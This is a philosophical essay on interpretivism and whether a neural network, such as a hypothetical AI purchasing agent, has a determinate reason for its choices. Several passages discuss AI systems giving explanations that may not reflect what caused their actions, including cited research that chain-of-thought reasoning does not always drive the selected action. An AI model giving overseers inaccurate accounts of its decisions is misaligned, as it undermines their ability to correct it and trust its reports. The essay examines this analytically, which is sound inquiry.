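# Interpretivism About the Reasons of Neural Networks: Real Patterns and the Indeterminacy of Interpretation

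## What it means to ask for a network's reason

Interpretivism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which a system has beliefs, desires and reasons if the best interpretation of its behavior ascribes them to it, whatever its inner workings look like. Philosophers developed these views mainly with people and animals in mind, but these views now also bear on artificial neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples and make decisions people used to make and answer for. The computation behind each decision is spread across many parts of the network, and no single part need look like a belief or a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can still have a determinate reason for a choice, that is, one particular reason rather than another.

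A company might instruct an AI purchasing agent to save money and cut emissions, then have it choose a supplier of cardboard boxes. The agent picks supplier X, which is cheaper and cleaner than every rival. When a manager asks why, it answers, "because it was cheaper." The case is realistic. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases. *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a product that its maker says can run procurement from intake through payment while people oversee selected decisions.

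### Three senses of "reason"

The word "reason" in the manager's question has several senses, and the agent's answer could be right in one and wrong in another.

In one sense, a reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an action, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Philosophers call this a normative reason. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, gives the example of a party where there will be dancing. Neither Ronnie nor Bradley knows about the dancing, but it is a reason for Ronnie to go, because he likes to dance, and no reason for Bradley, who dislikes it. A friend who knew about the dancing would mention it only to Ronnie.

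Freddie likes to dance too, and he knows about the dancing. He *has* a reason to go, in a second sense of the word, while for Ronnie there merely is one. Schroeder uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams to argue that the reasons an agent has are not just the favoring reasons it knows about. Bernie has asked for a gin and tonic and thinks he is holding one, but the glass contains gasoline. His mistake does not make a sip a good idea. Yet he has a reason to take one, and if he does, nobody would say that he drank for no reason. A purchasing agent with an out-of-date price list would be in much the same position.

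Freddie might still go to the party for another reason, such as seeing a friend. The reason for which an agent acts is its motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But a corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case that benefit is her motivating reason.

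A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which an agent acts, and not everything that explains an action is one. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that explains the killing is that he believes she was unfaithful. An engineer might likewise explain the agent's order for X by pointing to the examples on which the company trained it. That could be a good explanation, but the agent did not choose X in light of those examples.

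In the supplier case, price and emissions both favor X, and the agent received data on both. If it can have reasons at all, it presumably has these two, but it remains open which of them it acted on. The same encyclopedia entry gives a parallel case in which someone has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. This person may act on both reasons, or may recognize both and act on only one. The American philosopher Donald Davidson used the second possibility to argue that motivating reasons are causes.

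### Beliefs, desires and everyday explanation

Most accounts of acting for a reason require the agent to believe or know that reason. To choose X for the reason that X is cheaper, the agent must at least believe that X is cheaper. Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, which is a stance toward a proposition (roughly, what a declarative sentence expresses). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a sentence. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may doubt or fear the same proposition.

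The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. A belief that X is cheaper is true or false depending on the prices, while a desire that the company spend less is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on what the company then spends.

Neither a belief nor a desire produces an action alone. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep the rain off. Attitudes are therefore hard to infer from behavior, because different combinations can lead to the same act. The order for X fits a belief that X is cheaper and a desire to save money, but it fits a belief that X is cleaner and a desire to cut emissions equally well.

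People regularly explain one another in these terms. Philosophers call the practice folk psychology, and Daniel Dennett called its deliberate use to predict a system, by treating the system as a rational agent, the intentional stance. Many moral, legal, educational and clinical practices are thought to rest on folk psychology (*Folk Psychology as a Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). A court that wants to know whether a buyer took a bribe, for example, is asking for a motivating reason. Philosophers dispute whether such explanations describe hidden inner causes or only patterns in what people do. The dispute has some importance for the purchasing agent, since engineers can examine its inner workings in as much detail as they like.

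### What a language model is

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. At any moment each unit has a numerical value, its activation. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the arithmetic for one common type of unit. The computer multiplies each incoming activation *x* by a weight *w*, which sets the strength of that connection. It then adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

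f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose the incoming activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the constant is 0.1. The total is 0.8, and the unit passes 0.8 on to the next layer. If the second activation rises from 1 to 4, the total drops to −0.1 and the unit passes on zero. Many current models use a somewhat different function here, but it is no harder to understand. These models perform a great many such operations. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

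The agent's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, and its activations change with every input. So its lasting dispositions are in its weights, while it processes this week's offers for cardboard boxes in its activations.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its output is a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early model, had 50,257 tokens. A program selects one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it selects a stop token. It sometimes selects a less probable token because, as Pietsch notes, this makes the text more human-like. The same question can therefore get different answers.

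Nobody writes the weights by hand. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how they come about. At the start of training the model is no better than chance at predicting the next word. After each prediction the training procedure compares the model's output with the word that really came next, and uses the error to adjust the parameters. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

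L = −Σ p(i) log q(i),

where q(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. Only one term survives, so the loss is just −log q for the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The procedure, called gradient descent, works out in which direction to shift the parameters so that the loss falls, takes a small step that way, and repeats this over vast amounts of text. Developers usually train the model further on examples of the behavior they want, a stage known as fine-tuning.

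A company can turn such a model into a purchasing agent by connecting it to software that supplies offers and instructions as text and carries out the orders the model writes. Both the order for supplier X and the explanation "because it was cheaper" are strings of tokens. The model generates the explanation after the order, with the order already in its input. The explanation may draw on whatever produced the choice, or it may just be a plausible thing to say about that kind of purchase. Token-by-token generation allows either possibility.

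A network's reason would be easier to identify if the network had one unit for price and another for emissions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation: one computing element for each thing the network represents. They observe that its simplicity has led many people to assume it is the best way to use such hardware. In a distributed representation, a pattern across many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose "cheap" is a pattern of activity across units A, B and C, and "clean" is a pattern across B, C and D. An observer cannot tell from B alone which of the two is present, but may be able to from all four units. Real networks have far more units and patterns, and the stored information also overlaps in the weights.

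### Three questions about supplier X

The agent may not have had a reason at all. It might have picked X because X came first in the list, in which case neither price nor emissions affected the choice. A human counterpart, adapted from Warren Quinn, is a man who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, seeing nothing to be said for it. He does not seem to act for a reason. Language models may also have narrower desires than people do. Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that chatbots have many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play a "chat game" of producing responses that are cooperative by human conversational standards. If that holds for the purchasing agent, it never wanted to save anyone money. But Frankish was writing about systems that only exchange text. He credits humans with richer desires because their speech is embedded in a web of other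 behavior, and an agent that spends a company's budget has at least some of that other behavior.

The meaning of the question also depends on what "the agent" refers to. Frankish considers the abstract model, a copy running on a particular server, and the short-lived activity of a single chat session. If the agent is the activity of a single session, a manager who opens a new session on Friday to ask about Tuesday's order may be questioning a different agent with access to the first one's records.

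If the agent did act for a reason, we can still ask whether there is a fact about which one. Its choice of X fits being moved by price alone, by emissions alone, or by both. The agent's own explanation is some evidence, though uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models trained on rules of conduct that came with different motivations. After each choice, the researchers asked the model why it had made it, and a second model sorted the explanations. Models whose rules rested on a value cited good outcomes for America, models whose rules were assigned to them cited the rulebook, and models given only the rules mostly gave other reasons. This shows that training can shape how a model explains its choices, but not whether the consideration it cites also produced the choice.

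*Artificial Persons* (2026) is more hopeful about settling such matters. It cites 2025 research which established that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, does not always cause the action the model selects. It argues that if researchers can tell when a system is not acting from a given reason, they can presumably also tell when it is. This is suggestive, but ruling out one candidate is easier than showing that exactly one remains. A test might show that price had no influence and still leave emissions and list order as possible reasons.

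If we cannot find a network's reason for choosing X, the failure could be of several kinds. The reason might be a fact hidden in the weights and activations, like the definite but unknown number of coins in a purse at the bottom of the sea. The phrase "the reason" might be too loose for such a system, just as "heap" has no sharp boundary, so it is unclear whether a dozen grains of sand make one. Or there might be nothing to find, just as there is no fact about what Hamlet ate on his fifth birthday, because nothing in the play or outside it settles the matter.

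The difference matters to the manager in practice, because two reasons that support the same choice now can support different choices later. If X switches to a dirtier factory but stays cheap, an agent that chose X for its price will presumably reorder, and one that chose X for its emissions will look elsewhere, even though their records up to that day are identical. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a divergence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the second's based them on pro-American values. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on cheese choices. Afterwards the first favored affordable items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed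 more pro-American positions on political questions. The experiment shows that models that make the same choices can have different dispositions, and that the rationale supplied in training can determine which disposition a model acquires. It does not prove that either model picked a cheese *for* the reason in its documents.

Correcting the agent raises the same difficulty. If it chose based on price and the company cares more about emissions, someone should change its instructions or training before the two goals conflict. If it chose based on emissions, its purchasing doesn't need that correction, but the explanation it gave the manager was wrong.

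## What interpretivism claims

The purchasing agent can have chosen supplier X for a reason only if it has beliefs and desires. For interpretivists, this depends on whether ascribing them is the best way to make sense of what the agent does. Daniel Dennett developed this idea starting from how we predict complicated systems, and Donald Davidson starting from how we understand a stranger's speech.

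### Three stances toward a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one works out the move using the machine's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational opponent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects whatever move is sensible given that aim and knowledge.

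Byrne explains in *Interpretivism* that chess computers are far too complicated for the physical and design stances to be much use in practice. But a player who has never seen the program can still expect the computer to rescue a threatened queen. In another of Dennett's examples, someone says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, and nobody finds the remark odd.

An engineer with unlimited time could calculate the purchasing agent's order from the electrical states of the chips the agent runs on. Someone who knows how the company set up the software could predict that an order will go out by Friday in a certain format. A manager who wants to know which supplier the agent will pick does better to assume that it wants to save money and believes the price list.

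Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the concept of a system whose behavior we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it. Byrne finds Dennett's claim at that point obscure, since there are hints that such ascriptions are convenient but strictly false. By the end of the decade, the position was clearer and much bolder. In *True Believers*, Dennett claims that all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behavior is "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy," a claim he himself called perverse. On this view, to believe that X is cheaper is to be such a system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that X is cheaper.

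### Radical interpretation

Davidson built on a thought experiment by his mentor W. V. Quine, in which a linguist visits a people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai!" The linguist knows neither what his words mean nor what he believes, and radical interpretation is the task of working out both from scratch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the procedure.

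The interpreter first records which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, but she can often detect it before she knows what the sentence means. Suppose a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when he can see a rabbit. After many such observations she generalizes that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when and only when they can see a rabbit. She then takes the generalization as evidence for a statement about the language itself:

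"Gavagai!" is true when x says it at time t if and only if a rabbit is visible to x at t.

She needs a statement of this form for every sentence of the language, including those nobody has uttered yet. So she has to divide sentences into words and find rules for combining them. She might guess that "ga" means "there" and "gai" means "rabbit", and check this against other sentences that contain these sounds. No single observation confirms the guess directly, so she has to test her theory of the language as a whole.

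A generalization about what speakers hold true does not establish what is true, because whether a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true depends on both what it means and what he believes. Davidson called the result a "vector of two forces". If the man says "Gavagai!" when a cat runs past, the word might cover cats as well as rabbits, or he might have mistaken the cat for a rabbit. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but at the start she knows neither.

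The principle of charity lets the interpreter begin interpreting a speaker. It has two parts, coherence and correspondence. For coherence, she must assume that the speaker reasons logically, which helps her find the structure of his sentences. For correspondence, she must assume that he believes what she would believe in his position. When a rabbit is in plain view, she takes him to believe that there is a rabbit, which leaves only the meaning of "Gavagai!" unknown.

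Davidson treated charity less as a kindness than as a condition of interpretation, since he held that a creature whose behavior showed too little consistency would have no thoughts to interpret. Charity does not require the interpreter to maximize agreement. She may ascribe a false belief if what she knows about the speaker makes the error reasonable, and she has more room to do so when the belief is about a theory or a distant event than when it is about a rabbit in plain view.

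The same problem would arise if a purchasing agent tagged offers with a code of its own, say "Q7". If the tag appears on the cheapest offer in nineteen cases out of twenty, a charitable interpreter will probably take it to mean "cheapest" and look for an excusable mistake in the other case, such as an old price list. Another interpreter could give the tag a more complicated meaning that makes the agent right all twenty times. The question of indeterminacy is how often such rival interpretations fit all the evidence.

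So far this is only a method for finding out what someone thinks, and one could use it while believing that thoughts are hidden inner states. Davidson went further, writing that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn. He was not perfectly consistent about this. Byrne points to a late reply in which Davidson says he never argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation, only that human languages in fact are.

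### The Ideal Interpreter

Byrne, who rejects interpretivism, gives it a precise form that covers both philosophers:

x believes that p if and only if an Ideal Interpreter with the appropriate information, if there were one, would ascribe to x the belief that p.

The interpreter need not exist. The interpretivist also takes the statement to be a priori, meaning that we can know it by reflecting on the concept of belief, without experiments. Byrne does not let the interpreter start with any knowledge of x's attitudes, because that would make the statement trivial. If the interpreter were infallible by definition, the statement would be true of any subject matter.

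He compares this with a view in ethics, on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. On both views, there are no facts about the matter beyond those our best judgment would recognize. Many people find this plausible for goodness, but it is more surprising for beliefs, because we normally think that people can keep their beliefs to themselves.

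Interpretivism's claim depends on who the interpreter is. Dennett's interpreter is what Byrne calls a Homely Interpreter. She works out what someone believes the way ordinary people do, but without lapses of attention or errors about the non-mental facts. If blushing or blinking is relevant evidence by ordinary standards, she knows when her subject does it. She has to observe her subject, if only through hidden cameras, because nobody can write down in non-mental terms everything that such judgments draw on. Davidson's interpreter is a Radical Interpreter, who works more like a scientist in an utterly strange land. Her data are facts such as that a system produced the string "es regnet" while it was raining, and she could receive them in a laboratory without ever meeting the subject.

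If a language model outputs "because it was cheaper", a Homely Interpreter would read it as English, with its usual meaning. A Radical Interpreter would first have to establish that meaning from the circumstances in which the model produces the words.

Byrne argues that neither interpreter could discover everything a subject believes. Someone walking alone in a forest sees a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of it and soon forgets. The walker had the belief, and would have mentioned the rabbit to a hunter on the path. But no hunter came, and an interpreter who knows only what actually happened has no grounds for ascribing the belief. The interpreter would need to know what the walker would have done in other circumstances. Byrne argues that ordinary people and anthropologists have no such store of knowledge, so an interpreter who has it is no longer an idealized version of either.

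Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, defends a version of interpretivism that accepts the change. It requires only that there would be sufficient evidence of a thought in at least one suitable situation, actual or not. This seems reasonable, though much depends on which situations are suitable. The amended version is also easier to apply to a language model than to a walker, because engineers can repeatedly restore the model to the same state, give it a different input and see what it does. An interpreter of the purchasing agent could therefore obtain much of the evidence that is missing for the walker in the forest.

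### Behaviorism, instrumentalism and relativism

An analytic behaviorist defines each mental state by a pattern of behavior. This fails because, as in the umbrella example, what people do about a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Interpretivists avoid the problem because their interpreter ascribes many beliefs and desires together and asks whether the whole set makes sense of what the subject does. They also do not translate talk of belief into talk of movement, since Byrne's formula requires an interpreter who herself has beliefs. A weaker thesis, which Byrne calls supervenient behaviorism, is that two subjects with the same behavioral dispositions cannot differ mentally. Interpretivists can accept or reject this thesis. Davidson came close to accepting it for language when he wrote that observable behavior entirely determines meaning.

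Instrumentalists regard beliefs as useful fictions, and Dennett has sometimes sounded like one of them. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable." This is hard to reconcile with *True Believers*, which defines what it is to "really and truly" believe something. In another passage of that essay, which appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that when we talk of beliefs and desires, we describe patterns in human affairs that persist through a great deal of random physical variation. If these patterns are real, ascriptions of belief can be true as well as useful. This is the better reading of Dennett, partly because the instrumentalist reading would leave him with no distinctive view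 of what belief is.

Interpretivism need not make beliefs relative to whoever is interpreting. In *True Believers*, Dennett discusses two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is like whether she has a virus, an objective matter that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is like whether she has style or talent. Dennett called the second view interpretationism, and Byrne reports that Dennett took it to involve relativism and did not hold it. Byrne's formula avoids relativism because it refers to an ideal interpreter, so a manager who reads the agent differently from the ideal interpreter is mistaken. If the ideal is based on human beings as they actually are, a change in our habits of interpretation would not change what anyone believes. If two equally acceptable ideal interpreters disagreed, Byrne would treat the belief as indeterminate.

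### The marionette and the lookup table

Critics of interpretivism have looked for things that behave just like thinkers without being thinkers. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, whose nerves are linked by radio to a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given any history and present stimulation. The body therefore behaves as a human would in every situation, and an interpreter would ascribe beliefs to it. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs and is only a marionette.

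Byrne thinks the verdict is debatable. He considers the Martians and the distance misleading details, and thinks our view of the body should not change if someone shrank the computer and put it inside the skull. He adds that if the puppeteers' thoughts were essential to the example, the interpreter would need to know whether the Martians really think. They might be puppets of Venusians, and so on without end. But this does not fully answer Peacocke, whose complaint, as Cameron notes, was that the body and computer have no inner states related in the way that folk psychology takes belief, memory and intention to be related. A computer in the skull would be open to the same complaint.

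Ned Block, an American philosopher, described a machine with even simpler inner workings. A large team of programmers writes and stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types an opening remark, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it picks a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He extends the example to a robot body with a stored response for every sequence of sensory inputs.

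One reply is that nobody could build such a machine, because even the one-hour version would have to search through more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that interpretivists are making a claim about the concept of thought, so a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Cameron agrees, since if our concept of thought does not depend on what goes on inside a thinker, it presumably does not depend on what physics permits either.

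Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the machine lacks a capacity, and compares it with Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who courts Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him. Nobody who knew this would credit Christian with poetic ability. The machine likewise depends on its programmers, and could not have corrected silly answers if they had entered them. This explains well why the machine seems so stupid. But Block stipulated that the machine has a good answer to every input within the time limit, so it passes any test the interpreter can set in that time. To disqualify it, she would have to consider where its answers came from as well as what it can do.

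Cameron prefers to accept both the marionette and the table as thinkers and to explain away the intuition that they are not. For example, our sense that no such machine could exist may distort our judgment of what it would be like if it did. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who finds Block's verdict obvious.

A language model is not a lookup table like Block's, whatever one concludes about the table. GPT-2's vocabulary allows over 10⁸⁴ sequences of just 18 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but an hour's conversation can run to thousands of tokens. Even GPT-3 has far too few parameters to store a separate reply for every possible conversation, so it must produce its replies in some way that needs less storage. Block could still object to that method, but he would need a new argument.

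### Circularity and inner facts

An interpreter who ascribes a belief to someone must have a belief herself, so defining belief in terms of an interpreter seems circular. The definition may also lead to a regress, since her beliefs would depend on how a second interpreter would read her.

Byrne's formula escapes the charge because it states that two things always go together, with facts about belief on both sides, and does not reduce belief to something else. The second interpreter is harmless too if she is only hypothetical. But as Byrne stresses, the formula does not tell us what constitutes a belief. The philosopher David Lewis, who also wrote about radical interpretation, wanted to know how the physical facts about a person determine the facts about that person's beliefs. An interpretivist who responds as Byrne does leaves this question unanswered. Cameron likewise considers interpretivism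 least promising as an analysis of thought in non-mental terms. The modest version is still useful in the supplier case, because if it is true, we can find out whether the agent believes that X is cheaper by finding out what an ideal interpreter would say.

Interpretivists might deal with marionettes and tables more simply by letting the interpreter look inside them. Byrne allows this in principle. If discovering that someone is a hollow shell controlled from Mars would make us withdraw our ascriptions, the interpreter can know this too. But Dennett and Davidson saw no need for the interpreter to look inside the subject's head, and Dennett called his theory "maximally neutral" about inner structure.

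Whether this saves the view depends on how the interpreter uses the inner facts. If she uses them as evidence of what the system would do in other circumstances, interpretivism is unharmed, since the best interpretation still determines what the system believes. But if she refuses to ascribe beliefs to Block's machine, whatever it does, because it works by looking up answers, she has accepted that some kinds of inner organization rule out thought. Byrne's formula could still hold, provided that her judgment settles the matter and does not merely apply a rule such as "a stored sentence is a belief", which he says would leave the interpreter with nothing to do. However, interpretivism would lose its more distinctive claim, that a system can have beliefs whatever its inner workings. Cameron treats any further condition of this sort as a rejection of interpretivism, and that definition is more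 useful for discussing the purchasing agent.

People may also be confusing two subjects here. In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) separates the beliefs people ascribe to each other in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. Curry argues that either can occur without the other, much as the colors we see don't always match the physical properties of surfaces, and defends interpretivism only about everyday beliefs. On this view, an engineer who found no belief-like component in the purchasing agent would have learned something about its inner states, but would not yet have shown that the manager was wrong to say it believed X was cheaper.

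### Quasi-beliefs

Most philosophers do not accept that being interpretable in the right way is enough for belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the interpretivist's definition without settling that dispute, an approach he calls quasi-interpretivism. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behavior is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes that p. Quasi-desires work the same way. Chalmers, as quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, says this is exactly what an interpretivist means by belief, but he stipulates it only as the meaning of a new word and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

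The manager can therefore say that the agent quasi-believes that X is cheaper and quasi-desires to save money, and can predict its orders on that basis, without deciding whether it really believes anything. Chalmers thinks the quasi-believer is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Of the candidates that Frankish considered, this is closest to the single chat session.

Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba robot vacuum with a map has them, since we can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor. Congdon objects that this leaves out whatever makes a language model more interesting than a vacuum cleaner, and that a single prompt telling the model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a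 core of consistency, and that current models have one. That seems right for a purchasing agent whose instructions stay fixed, but less so for a chatbot whose users can give it a new character at any time.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) accept that quasi-beliefs are useful for prediction and explanation, but argue that behavior alone cannot show whether they are genuine. They urge particular caution about language models, because developers train them to reproduce human conversation, which makes imitation a rival explanation for much of what looks like belief. Nobody supposes that an animal learned to behave as if in pain by imitating creatures in pain. A committed interpretivist would answer that a sufficiently good and lasting imitation of a believer is a believer. Chalmers can stay neutral on this question, so the manager cannot use his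 definition to determine whether the agent had a real reason or only a quasi-reason.

Chalmers's definition also depends heavily on the word "appropriate". One can interpret a stone as wanting to stay where it is and believing that keeping still is the best way to do so. Dennett can reject this interpretation because it doesn't help us predict anything about the stone that we couldn't predict just as easily without it.

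## When a pattern in behavior is real

A manager's claim that the purchasing agent wants to save money helps to predict something, unlike the claim that the stone wants to stay put. But a useful description can still be false, so an interpretivist has to explain what would make the manager's claim true. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers that ascriptions of belief and desire describe patterns in behavior, and he borrows a mathematical test for whether a pattern is real.

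### Bar code

Dennett's test case is a set of six small black-and-white pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F. The same program printed each one as ten rows of ninety dots. The underlying pattern, which he calls bar code, alternates ten black dots with ten white ones in every row to form five black bars. The program also added random noise in varying amounts. The bars are almost perfect in D and still visible in A and C, which have 25 percent noise. In F nobody can see them.

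Suppose someone has to send a frame to a friend, who must reproduce it exactly. She can always send the color of every dot in turn. This list is the bit map, and it takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For frame D, she can save space by sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a short list of exceptions. For a frame of pure noise, she can't send anything shorter than the bit map. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series will reproduce it. Building on this definition, Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

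The size of the saving depends on the noise. If the noise flips each dot with probability p, the best possible code for the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is about each dot. Stating the pattern itself adds a small fixed cost, which the table leaves out.

| Dots flipped | Exceptions expected | Bits to name them one by one | Bits with the best code |
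|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett's sample description of D lists the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88"). Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so this method saves nothing at 10 percent noise, and for A and C it is much worse than the bit map. Dennett is still right that A and C contain a real pattern, because a better code saves about 170 of the 900 bits. At 50 percent noise, as in F, that code saves nothing. The same program printed F and the other frames, but Dennett thinks we should be suspicious of the idea of a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle.

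Giving each frame a name, so that the single letter F stood for all 900 dots, would not shorten the descriptions in general. The names would have to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so they would need up to 900 bits themselves.

By this test, a single order from the purchasing agent is too little data to contain a pattern. If the agent picked X from eight suppliers, an observer can report that choice in three bits, and no statement about what the agent wants is likely to be shorter. The pattern has to be in a long series of orders, or in what the agent would order if the offers were different. An interpretivist who says that the agent picked X to save money is fitting one order into that larger pattern.

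### Two bettors

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown are betting on the color of the next dot. Jones predicts a plain bar code in a noisy frame and allows for many errors when choosing which odds to accept. Brown has noticed that some of what Jones calls noise follows a rule of its own, so he gets only 5 percent of the dots wrong. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that it is making him rich, perhaps richer than Brown, because his simple method lets him place more bets.

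Suppose Jones's pattern gets a third of the dots wrong. By the entropy formula, listing his exceptions takes about 826 bits and listing Brown's takes about 258. Brown's description of the frame is therefore shorter if his extra rule takes fewer than about 570 bits to state. Dennett thinks the longer description can still be preferable, depending on how dangerous errors are, how quickly one has to decide and how much calculation one can do. Engineers make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics, knowing that Einstein's is more accurate. In the case of folk psychology, he thinks we mostly inherited the trade-off from biological and cultural evolution.

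A manager might likewise expect the agent to buy the cheapest boxes, and accept that this prediction will sometimes be wrong. An analyst might use a longer rule, that the agent buys the cheapest boxes except from suppliers with a history of late deliveries. If both predict the agent's orders better than chance, both have found a real pattern in them.

### A chess player made of cells

The frames are very different from beliefs and desires, and Dennett uses the Game of Life to connect them. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, which has no players. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and one rule determines each step. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. Otherwise, it will be off.

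Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the whole future of the grid without error. But some configurations can also be described as objects that move and interact. A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, slightly further to the southeast. An eater is a configuration that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. No cell ever moves, yet an observer who talks about moving gliders can predict a good deal with little effort. These predictions are usually right, but they can fail because stray debris can break a glider.

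One can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometers across if each cell were a millimeter wide. The computer could run a chess program. To predict its next move from the rule for cells, an observer would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could predict it by working out White's best move. Dennett adds that this saves no more calculation than we save in ordinary life, where we expect a person to duck a thrown brick without thinking about neurotransmitters.

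Most of this enormous saving comes from describing the cells as a chess game, not from ascribing a desire to win. An observer who thought the machine chose legal moves at random would get that part of the saving too. Dennett remarks in a footnote that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, that leaves three, so reporting the move takes about 1.6 bits instead of 4.9. This gain is modest, though it adds up over a long game, and it is the part that supports the claim that the machine wants to win. The purchasing agent is similar. A description of its chips as placing an order is vastly shorter than a record of their voltages, but this is no evidence that the agent cares about price.

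### Sharp edges from a blurred process

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, held that thoughts are sentences in an inner language, written somehow in the brain. He thought the patterns in people's behavior are reliable because they match an order inside the person. On his view, we see that order imperfectly because people make slips when they act and observers make errors. The bar code frames fit this picture well, because their program draws perfect bars and then adds noise.

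Dennett replies with a second set of frames, in his Figure 4, that look much the same but were made in almost the opposite way. He began with black dots that were densest around five evenly spaced centers and thinned out gradually on both sides along a bell curve, so the picture had no edges. He then repeatedly chose a place at random, looked at three dots one above another, and gave all three the color of the majority.

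A rough calculation, which treats the dots in a column as independent, explains the result. If 70 percent of the dots are black, three of them will have a black majority with probability 3(0.7)² − 2(0.7)³, or about 0.78. A second round raises this to 0.88 and a third to 0.96. A column that starts at 30 percent black falls to about 4 percent in the same three rounds. Columns that start only slightly above or below one half also move away from it, but more slowly. The picture ends up with black bars that have fairly sharp edges, even though no step in the procedure draws an edge.

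A careful observer can tell these frames from the first set because some of the edges are a dot or so out of place. Dennett admits this and adds that fine tuning could reduce the difference. He argues that even someone who knows which process produced the picture can reasonably keep describing it as bar code.

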